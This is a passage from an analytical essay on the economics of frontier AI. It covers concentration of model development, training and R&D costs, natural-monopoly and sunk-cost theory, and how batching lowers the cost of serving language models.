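The companies' gain is large, considering that they averaged only 23 papers a year per computer science conference. The top universities' gain is harder to explain by computing power alone, because Ahmed and Wahed say these universities also lacked the compute and large datasets that companies had. But these universities had trained scientists and were the companies' main collaborators. Companies were also hiring professors away, including 180 from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a study the paper cites. An analysis of the papers' wording showed that large companies published more on deep learning than either elite or other universities. A shortage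 of compute at universities could explain this, but so could a shortage of data or staff.

A 2024 study led by Tamay Besiroglu found that purely academic teams had a shrinking presence in compute-intensive fields, particularly research on large general models, according to Marciniak's summary in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Marciniak also writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that groups without industrial-scale compute can still study efficient methods, smaller models and applications. But they may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems.

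Industry produced 60% of notable AI models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford figures that Marciniak cites. Stanford HAI reports that industry's share rose to 91.6% in 2025, or 87 of 95 models. Academic institutions working alone produced one, and five came from collaborations between industry and academia. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

Epoch AI picks these models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or being highly cited. A hospital's fine-tuned classifier would rarely qualify, so the count is good evidence of who leads the field but weak evidence of who can do deep learning.

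### When building a system pays

Even with identical technology, a system may be worth building for one company but not for another. *Deep pockets* (Borge, 2022), an MIT thesis supervised by Neil Thompson, starts from the fact that the costs and benefits of deep learning grow at different rates as a system's performance improves and as a company uses it more.

A simple invented example shows what follows. Suppose developing a system with error rate e costs K/e⁴ dollars, where K is a constant, in line with the fourth-power relation that Thompson's team derived from statistical theory. A company uses the system n times, and each mistake costs it c dollars. Its total cost is then

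K/e⁴ + nce

The first term rises as the company aims for fewer errors, and the second falls. The total is lowest when e = (4K/nc)^(1/5). A company with 1,000 times as many uses as another should therefore aim for about a quarter of the error rate, since 1,000^(1/5) ≈ 4. It spends about 250 times as much on development, but only a quarter as much per use, so it could profitably sell the service to the smaller company.

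Borge similarly concludes that for a given size of deployment, one level of performance brings the greatest net benefit, and that higher performance is worthwhile only above a certain size. Demand therefore tends to concentrate, and new platforms emerge to serve it.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, apply this idea to jobs that involve looking at things. They imagine a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000, and for whom checking ingredients is about 6% of the work. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. In the study's main estimate, engineering alone costs $1.765 million up front, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over five years, at the study's 5% discount rate, that comes to about $2.9 million, so about 44 such bakeries would have to share one system to cover the engineering.

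Svanberg and colleagues found that if US businesses outside farming each built their own systems, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for only 23% of the wages paid for visual work. Changing the price of a rented chip from $0.34 an hour to $0.10 or $1 made relatively little difference. Even with free data, free computing and minimal engineering, the figure rose to only 49%. Most small companies in this study would have little reason to build their own systems even if compute were free, which suggests that deep learning's need for compute isn't their main obstacle.

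These estimates predate today's general models. A baker can now photograph a tray and ask a chatbot about it, with no engineering, but the answer may not be reliable enough to replace the bakers' own checks.

### Renting by the request

If a single shared system did each visual task for the whole economy, automation would be cost-effective for 88% of the wages paid for those tasks, instead of 23%. Far more companies could use AI, but each task would have only one supplier. Renting AI by the request can widen use in this way while leaving production to a few companies. The supplier pays the fixed cost once and recovers it by charging many customers per request, so none of them has to be large. The revenue also helps the supplier pay for its next model.

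Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly. Selling to thousands of separate companies is expensive, some won't share the data a supplier needs, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound scans. Such differences leave room for specialist suppliers. General-purpose language models have fewer of these problems because, as the researchers acknowledge, language skills seem to carry over between settings much better than visual ones.

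AI use has in fact spread to many small companies. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys as of 22 October 2026:

| Employees | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
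| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The largest businesses are less than twice as likely to use AI as the smallest. Among all US businesses, use rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For part of that time, use grew only among larger businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported no significant change between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

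A lot of this use is probably quite light. Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and about 12% of the largest companies answered yes that September. By February 2026, with the broader question, about 30% did. Some of the increase may be real growth, but the old question was not meant to cover simple tasks like drafting emails. A working paper from the Census Bureau, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. (In October the questionnaire began calling the technology "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order, which may affect later results.)

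Other surveys report very different rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Adoption rates like these count a shop with a chatbot subscription the same as a bank that trains its own models.

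## When a high fixed cost leaves room for few companies

A company has to pay to develop a frontier model before anyone subscribes to it. Premise 2, that this cost is high, is true. The best-known figures understate the cost because they usually cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Whether a high cost leaves room for only a few companies is less clear, since that also depends on the size of the market and on what rivals gain by spending more.

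### What a frontier model costs

The most expensive final training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, adjusted for inflation, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. Each estimate includes the cost of the chips only for the share of their working life that the run used, so buying the machines would cost far more.

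Companies spend several times more on the rest of development than on the final training run. Before a final run, they test ideas at smaller sizes, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final runs of released models. They also studied MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of each released model's final run, they divided the number of training operations by a chip's realistic speed and multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. Final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending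 at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, and the estimate for one of those models is especially rough. In all three cases, the larger part of the bill includes failed runs, but the estimates don't separate them from other experiments.

Compute is the largest item but far from the only one. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the other two:

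| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

None of these lines shows the cost of data separately. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a study of competition in AI, the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites block OpenAI's data-collecting software. Such blocking favours companies like Google and Meta, which have data from their own platforms. If developers generate text with models instead, the expense is counted as part of the cost of compute.

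Total spending has grown quickly. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's research and development expense rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The 2024 figures come from leaked accounts, first published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Combined with Denain and Wu's estimate, they imply that final runs made up only about 6% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure costs, which include serving customers, reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

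### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that competed with leading American ones. According to its technical report, training took about 2.79 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, including 2.66 million for pretraining. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a training cost of about $5.6 million.

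The figure is plausible for what it covers. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, 37 billion out of 671 billion. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, or 9.5 × 10²⁴ in 2.66 million hours. The chips therefore needed to run at about 35% of that peak speed, which is good but not unusual.

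DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the machines. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million before networking or buildings, although the run occupied them for less than two months. If the final run was the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million on research compute in total. The upper estimate is about ten times the famous figure, but only about a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

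DeepSeek was following companies that had already shown what worked. Denain and Wu note that if most of the money goes to exploration, a competitor who learns the results can repeat them for a fraction of the original cost. The competitor can learn from papers and rumours, or train on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models in this way. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, since they need fewer experiments. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence from spending shares is weak. DeepSeek's low cost is better evidence that premise 2 applies much more strongly to companies that want to lead than to those content to follow.

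### Average cost and natural monopoly

Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model, and running it costs $2 per million tokens. If F is the fixed cost, c the running cost per unit and q the number of units sold, the average cost per unit is

F/q + c

With a million tokens as the unit, a company that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $10 + $2 = $12. One that sells a billion units has an average cost of $1 + $2 = $3, so it could charge $4 and make a good profit at a price that would ruin the smaller company. (This assumes that running costs per token are the same for both. A busy data centre actually runs models more cheaply, which widens the gap.)

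A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply at a lower total cost than two or more could. Under the formula above, every market is a natural monopoly, because a second company adds another F and saves nothing. But the extra cost per unit depends on how large F is relative to the market, and it can be trivial. If two companies split a market of a billion units equally, each has an average cost of $4, compared with $3 for a monopolist. If they split 10 billion units, the averages are $2.20 and $2.10, and customers might gladly pay another ten cents to have a choice. But if the fixed cost also rises to $10 billion, the averages in the larger market are $4 and $3 again.

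Leading companies seem to be spreading their research costs over more revenue. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 91 cents on research compute for every dollar of revenue, based on Epoch AI's figures. In the first half of 2026 its entire research and development expense, including staff, was about 60 cents per dollar. (Revenue for that half-year was about $16.4 billion, calculated from quarterly figures in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.) OpenAI's research and development expense fell from $2.11 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to roughly $1.50 in 2025. An entrant with a similar research budget but few customers would spend far more on research per dollar of revenue.

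A company has economies of scope if it can make several products together for less than separate companies could make them. Korinek and Vipra give the example of a single model that edits text, plans holidays, finds errors in computer code and offers health advice. If pretraining costs $1 billion and adapting the model to each of two uses costs $50 million, one company can serve both uses for $1.1 billion, while two specialists that each pretrain a model spend $2.1 billion in total. A specialist can avoid most of the pretraining cost by adapting someone else's model, but then it depends on that model's maker.

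### Korinek and Vipra's argument

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into a high fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each area, and a low cost per use. They conclude that this creates large economies of scale and scope. They add that the cost of a leading model has been growing several-fold a year, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer companies. They think this realisation helped bring about the takeover-like deals of 2024, such as Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing agreement. But the market has also been growing, and they consider it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will grow faster.

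Korinek and Vipra then ask whether the market could tip, meaning that after years of fierce competition one company or a few end up with nearly all the customers. This happened with many online platforms, which had economies of scale and network effects (each user makes the service more useful to others), improved as they collected data from users, and benefited from users' reluctance to switch. Foundation models, the general-purpose models they study, also have economies of scale and users who are reluctant to switch. Their network effects are much weaker, because ChatGPT gets hardly any more useful to one person when a friend joins. Data from users helps, but it isn't the main source of better models. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company that is behind can even gain on the leader if each additional piece of data is worth much less than the one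 before. They worry more about a leading lab using its own models to build better ones, which might widen its lead.

Another concern is vertical integration, in which one company controls successive stages of production, such as chips, cloud services, models and office software. A cloud company that also makes models could refuse to sell computing capacity to a rival developer, or charge it too much. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and an emerging competitor, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. But integration can also lower prices. If a chip maker, a cloud company and a model developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays all three margins, whereas a single company doing all three jobs would often earn more by charging less in total.

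Korinek and Vipra made their argument much more cautious between versions. In the first draft, from September 2023, they argued that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable models. GPT-4 was well ahead then, and ChatGPT and Microsoft products using OpenAI's models took 69% of spending on generative AI that year. By the November 2024 revision, which *Economic Policy* published in 2025, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers, OpenAI's best model had only a 55.3% chance of beating Google's on a given request. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. In the revision, they wrote that economies of scale "may create a tendency" towards concentration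 in the future.

The cost structure was the same in both versions, so a high fixed cost is not enough to predict a natural monopoly. A forecast must also account for how much companies will choose to spend.

### Why a bigger market may not admit more companies

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why a market can have room for only a few companies even as it grows. A sunk cost is money that a company cannot get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are fixed, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. A larger market can cover more of these costs, so more companies enter. Other sunk costs are endogenous, which means that companies choose how much to spend. Research and advertising are examples, because spending more on them wins customers from rivals. When such a market grows, winning customers becomes more valuable, so companies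 spend more. The cost of competing therefore rises with the size of the market, and there may never be room for another company.

One simple version of his model makes the difference clear. Let S be the total annual sales of the market and N the number of companies, all with equally good products. Each company gets 1/N of the sales. In this model it also keeps 1/N of the price as its margin over running costs, since more rivals mean lower margins. It therefore earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost F. New companies enter until this profit just covers the cost, so S/N² = F and

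N = √(S/F)

With a fixed entry fee, a market four times as large has twice as many companies.

Now let companies choose their quality, measured by how much customers will pay for the product. Suppose that raising quality by 1% costs γ% more. Each company increases its spending until the profit from a little more quality equals the cost, which in this model happens when 2S(N − 1)²/N³ = γF. Replacing F with S/N² removes S from the equation altogether:

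(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

The number of companies now depends only on how expensive quality is. The table compares a fixed fee of $1 billion with two cases in which companies choose their spending. In one, spending ten times as much doubles what customers will pay (γ = 3.3), and in the other it raises what they will pay by only 20% (γ = 12.6). The results are rounded down to whole companies.

| Annual sales of the market | Fixed fee of $1 billion | Ten times the spending doubles what customers pay | Ten times the spending adds 20% |
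|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| $36 billion | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| $100 billion | 10 | 3 | 8 |

In the third column, each of the three companies spends about $0.8 billion a year on quality in the smallest market and $8.9 billion in the largest.

Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, concentration could be much lower in larger markets. In industries that advertise heavily, such as breakfast cereals and soft drinks, a few companies kept a large share even in the biggest markets. His *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) extended the theory to research spending.

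### Whether frontier AI fits the theory

Recent history fits it fairly well. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts annualised revenue in August 2026 at above $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, but warns that the two may count revenue differently. Their combined revenue is about 35 times the 2023 market. With a constant entry fee, the formula would give about six times as many companies. But Korinek and Vipra listed four leading labs in late 2024, and Epoch AI describes five labs as the frontier in computing power in late 2025. Spending rose instead. This evidence is only suggestive, because three years is a short time for new companies to form and the two counts of labs use different criteria.

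Sutton's mechanism only works if better quality attracts many customers. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 is some evidence that it does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors', but he also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue still grew by almost half in three months, so customers weren't leaving all at once.

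The formula also makes the earlier evidence about scaling more ambiguous. If customers paid only for better prediction, which has diminishing returns, γ would be high and the market would have room for quite a few companies. If they pay for success at long tasks, where small gains in accuracy matter most, γ is low and few companies survive. The market could also split, with a handful of companies selling models for the hardest work and many more selling cheap ones for tasks like summarizing email.

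Such niches weaken the theory's prediction if research for one group of customers doesn't help win another. A company that makes a tool for reading X-rays has little to fear from a competitor's spending on tools for legal documents. General-purpose models are different, because one pretraining run improves many skills at once. A company that spends heavily to improve its model for programmers may also take customers from specialized companies in other fields.

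A high fixed cost leaves room for few companies only if they also improve quality through fixed costs rather than higher running costs. Pretraining is a fixed cost, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of each answer. Not all the spending is sunk, either. A model that competitors have overtaken is worth little, but companies can still rent out their chips. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns one of the five labs, now rents out some of its computing capacity, including to Anthropic and Google.

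Epoch AI considers it hard to keep a market advantage at a fixed level of capability, because open models trail the leaders by less than a year. This gives a leader less time to earn back its spending, so it has less to gain from spending more. A company that wants to stay at the frontier must also keep spending, which makes the fixed cost more like an annual expense. Sutton's conditions therefore seem to hold where customers insist on the best general-purpose model, but only weakly elsewhere.

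### Faster demand and different models

The number of viable companies could still rise if demand outgrows fixed costs. Epoch AI estimates that annualised revenue has grown about 10-fold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI since each passed $1 billion. Compute spending has grown more slowly, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it is an imperfect measure of fixed cost, but the comparison suggests that demand is outgrowing fixed costs at both companies.

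Sutton would reply that fixed costs are high because demand is high. Extra revenue makes it worth spending more on the next model, and an entrant has to keep up with the new budget. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The latest quarter also interrupts the trend at Anthropic. Nolan reports that revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, while operating expenses rose 65%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. That includes $2 billion in non-cash charges, mostly unrelated to the cost of building models, and the company attributes the increase mainly to expensive short-term compute.

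Models also differ, and buyers can use several. In Korinek and Vipra's leaderboard data, the fourth-ranked model won about 42% of comparisons with the first. Some of this is people's taste, but it suggests that a buyer who sent each request to the most suitable model could do better than one who always used the leader. Several companies could then survive with different strengths. Flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from signing up to more than one service, but businesses that pay per request can switch more freely, especially through intermediaries that offer many models. However, this helps only companies that are already close to the frontier, because even a buyer who uses several models has no reason to add one that is worse at everything.

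### Price competition among a few sellers

Prices can be low even when there are few sellers. In the textbook case of Bertrand competition, two companies with identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit, which is about as good for customers as having a hundred sellers. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in 2024 was close to this, since many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

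But it cannot last when the sellers have large fixed costs. In the earlier example, competition would push the price to $2 per million tokens, and each company would lose its entire $1 billion. Eventually some would run out of money or merge. Sutton's theory therefore implies that tougher price competition leads to fewer companies. Investors can postpone this for years if each hopes its own company will survive.

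By 2026 the leading companies faced some pressure on prices but were not in a full price war. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's revenue in 2025 exceeded the cost of running its models by 40% of sales. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was only 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, but about as much as its operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and the charitable charges, it had an operating margin of 15%. Anthropic was earning something towards its fixed costs, but not the profits expected of a secure monopoly.

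### If capital is the only barrier

Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, suggests that capital may be the only real barrier to building a frontier model. Competitors know broadly how to build one, and models have weaker network effects than search engines or social networks. If Evans is right, the industry may have few companies, none of them well protected from competition, because another rich company can enter whenever profits look attractive.

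The entry of new companies since 2021 gives this some support. Anthropic started that year and xAI in 2023, and neither began with a cloud business. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Investors will evidently finance a company they expect to succeed.

But a newcomer gets less for its money. Anthropic has said that compute costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under its multi-year deals, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's total spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion. A company that arrives late may have to pay the higher price or wait for new data centres. It also has to hire researchers from the leading labs, which Korinek and Vipra say usually requires paying a premium. Some of the capital for AI labs has come from companies with their own stake in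 AI. Microsoft and Nvidia invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon in Anthropic. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that investors not back its rivals.

A potential entrant also has to consider how far prices could fall after it enters. In the example with a $1 billion fixed cost, an established company has already spent the money, so it is better off selling at $2.50 per million tokens than not selling at all. The newcomer would need to sell 2 billion units at that price to recover its development costs, and by then it would probably need a new model. Investors who foresee this may refuse to fund entry even when established companies are making good profits.

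## Why a busy data centre runs models more cheaply

The formula for average cost, F/q + c, used the same running cost c for every company. In fact c varies, as stated in Premise 3, because a chip that answers hundreds of requests at once produces each token far more cheaply than a chip that answers one. In principle, the difference can exceed a factor of 100. That is a serious disadvantage for anyone who wants to run a large model just for themselves. Whether it also favours Google or Microsoft over a company with a hundred chips depends on how much traffic an operator needs before more traffic stops lowering the cost per token.

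### One reading for many requests

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, whose tokens it can process together because they are all available at the start. It then writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip reads the model's parameters from its memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the latest token, and the reading takes much longer than the multiplication.

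Operators therefore combine requests from different users into a batch. Goedecke describes the process in *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally*. The server puts the latest token of each request in a queue and takes, for example, 128 tokens at a time. It stacks their numbers into one grid, multiplies the grid by the parameters, splits the result into 128 new tokens and sends each to its user. The chip reads the parameters once instead of 128 times.

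An H100 can do the arithmetic for about 295 tokens in the time it takes to read a model's eight-bit parameters from memory once, so about that many tokens can share each reading. According to NVIDIA, the chip reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Its advertised speed for eight-bit arithmetic is 3,958 trillion operations a second, but that assumes half the model's parameters are zero. For ordinary models the speed is half that, or about 590 operations for every byte read. Each eight-bit parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per token, which gives about 295 tokens.

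Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and holds a model with 70 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token. The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory once.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | $11.61 |
| 10 | 48 | $1.16 |
| 100 | 48 | $0.12 |
| 295 | 48 | $0.04 |
| 590 | 24 | $0.04 |

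Up to 295 requests in a batch, each additional user lowers the cost per request without making anyone wait longer. Beyond that, the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and a larger batch slows everyone down without lowering the cost further. Real chips don't reach these speeds, and this one wouldn't have enough spare memory for 295 conversations, but the proportions explain why serving one user at a time is so expensive.

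The penalty applies mostly to output, because a prompt of 2,000 tokens is already a batch, even if only one person sent it. Speculative decoding partly remedies the penalty by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single reading. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of a model with 405 billion parameters at the same cost per token.

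### Models with many experts

Mixture-of-experts models need much more traffic to get the same saving. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the parameters sit in 256 blocks, called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. Different requests usually need different experts, so fewer requests share each read of an expert's parameters from memory.

Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, a study from the German company Aleph Alpha, calculate how many experts a batch of N tokens needs on average, if all experts are equally popular:

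256 × (1 − (31/32)^N)

One token needs eight experts. Ten tokens need about 70, almost nine times as many, so batching them saves very little. A batch of 128 needs about 252, so at that size or larger the chips read nearly the whole model each time. In practice, tokens use some experts more often than others, which helps small operators a little. Mazurek and Schreiber ran a batch of 32 and found it was faster than they had predicted.

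Each expert receives an average of 8/256, or 1/32, of the tokens, so a batch must contain about 32 × 295, or roughly 9,400, tokens for the average expert to process 295. With a batch of 295 tokens, an ordinary model reads 295 times fewer parameters per token than it would for a lone request. DeepSeek-V3 has to read nearly all of its 671 billion parameters for the same batch, or about 2.3 billion per token. It reads 37 billion for a lone request, so batching reduces the parameters read per token only about 16-fold.

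### What requests cannot share

For each conversation, the system also stores a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and reads it again for each new token. Other requests can't use this cache, so a bigger batch doesn't lower its cost per request.

With long documents, reading the cache can make up most of the cost. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. Its cache for one conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes. Once a batch contains more than about seven such conversations, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, reading the cache costs about $6 per million output tokens, even for the operator of a giant data centre. Newer designs reduce this problem. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores about a sixth as much per token, so batching helps it even with fairly long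 texts.

The cache also takes up memory, which does favour larger installations. Mazurek and Schreiber tested DeepSeek's model on 32 H100 chips, a size they think a large enterprise could reasonably maintain. Above 1,024 simultaneous requests, the caches no longer fitted in memory, and total output stopped rising. They calculate that the system could hold at most 279 requests if each conversation had 32,768 tokens. In a larger installation each chip stores fewer experts, which leaves more room for conversations.

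### Paying for speed

An operator can also choose to run small batches, because some customers want their answers faster. Erdil's model describes this choice with two formulas, which in simplified form are:

time per token = communication time + the larger of (bytes read ÷ (n × memory speed)) and (operations ÷ (n × arithmetic speed))

cost per token = n × price of a chip per second × time per token ÷ batch size

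Here n is the number of chips that share the model. More chips finish the reading sooner, but they have to exchange intermediate results several times in every layer, and even a small exchange can take tens of microseconds. These delays grow with n, so there is a maximum speed, however much the operator spends. Larger batches also mean more data to exchange, so the operator has to shrink the batch to get close to that maximum, and each request then bears a larger share of the cost.

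Assuming that customers value speed highly, Erdil finds that a sensible compromise for DeepSeek-V3 is 54 H100s and a batch of 247. Each user then gets 116 tokens a second at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens. The fastest possible arrangement uses 14 chips to serve a single user at 215 tokens a second. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $36 per million tokens, which is 33 times as much for less than twice the speed.

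Measurements show the same pattern. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested a newer DeepSeek model on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, using recorded sessions of programming agents. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.008 per million tokens at 103 tokens a second, with about 415 simultaneous users, and $0.11 at 234 tokens a second, with about two users. (These figures are very low partly because they count input tokens, most of which the system had already processed and stored.) According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), the "fast modes" that some companies sell work the same way, running requests in smaller batches at a higher price, without special hardware.

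### The test on 96 chips

In May 2025 the team behind SGLang, a free program for running language models, published a test of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 rented H100 chips in 12 servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports that each server processed 52,300 input tokens a second or generated 22,300 output tokens a second, for prompts of 2,000 tokens. The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged.

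The team assigned prompts and answers to separate groups of servers so that long prompts wouldn't interrupt answers in progress. They spread the experts over all the chips in a group and put copies of the busiest experts on several chips. To write answers, they used nine servers, or 72 chips, which handled 18,432 requests at once (256 per chip). The software divided these requests into two halves, so that one half could compute while the other half's data travelled between chips. Each half had 9,216 tokens, close to the 9,400 in the calculation above.

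In an older arrangement, where each pair of servers ran its own copy of the model, output per server was 5.2 times lower. That implies a cost of about $1.04 per million output tokens.

A single rented server with eight H100s can't run this version of the model, because the parameters take up 671 gigabytes and the server has 640 gigabytes of memory. Suppose that a home workstation costs $10,000, lasts three years and reads 800 gigabytes a second from memory. If it runs a version of the model compressed to four bits per parameter, it has to read 18.5 gigabytes for each token, so it can write at most 43 tokens a second.

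| How someone runs DeepSeek-V3 | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Home workstation, one hour a day | $59 |
| 14 rented H100s, one user at top speed | $36 |
| Home workstation, day and night | $2.40 |
| Pairs of rented servers, full load | $1.04 |
| Nine rented servers, full load | $0.20 |

The home figures leave out electricity, and the $36 comes from Erdil's model, so only large differences in this table mean much. Most of the saving comes from keeping the machines busy. Two full servers already bring the cost down to about a dollar, and going from two to nine saves about another dollar.

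The $0.20 figure somewhat understates the cost. The team tested the two stages separately, and the figure covers writing the answer but not reading the prompt. Service would also have been slow, with users waiting two to five seconds for an answer to start and then receiving only about ten tokens a second. DeepSeek's own figures, reported by The Decoder, include both stages. Its models generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours on chips that would have cost $87,072 to rent, also at $2 an hour. That is $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of reading all the prompts. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a sister model with the same design costs $0.44 per million output tokens on H100s at a faster 45 tokens a second, and $0.10 on Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

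### How large an operator has to be

A busy operator can run models more cheaply than a lone user, but it follows that the biggest operator is cheapest only if average cost keeps falling as traffic grows. People who argue that scale concentrates AI often overlook this condition. Economists call the smallest output at which average cost is close to its lowest level the minimum efficient scale. Companies above it gain little from growing further.

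The scale needed to run models cheaply seems to be well below a hyperscaler's. Erdil points out that once a batch has reached its best size, an operator should send further requests to another copy of the system. A company with a hundred times the traffic runs a hundred copies, and each token costs about the same.

The nine servers that generated answers in the SGLang test could produce about 17 billion tokens a day, roughly a tenth of what DeepSeek produced in that 24-hour period. Renting all 96 chips for a year at $2 an hour each costs $1.7 million, which many startups can afford. If a typical subscriber has an answer in progress 1% of the time, it would take about 1.8 million subscribers to supply the 18,432 requests in the SGLang test. Finding that many customers may be harder than paying for the chips. A faster service, such as the one in Erdil's example, would need only about 25,000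 subscribers to fill its batch of 247.

Mazurek and Schreiber are less optimistic about small operators. Providers often promise a minimum speed, perhaps 20 tokens a second, which limits the size of their batches. Smaller installations reach that limit sooner, and the two see this as a natural advantage for companies with hundreds of thousands of customers, though that is still far fewer than Microsoft has.

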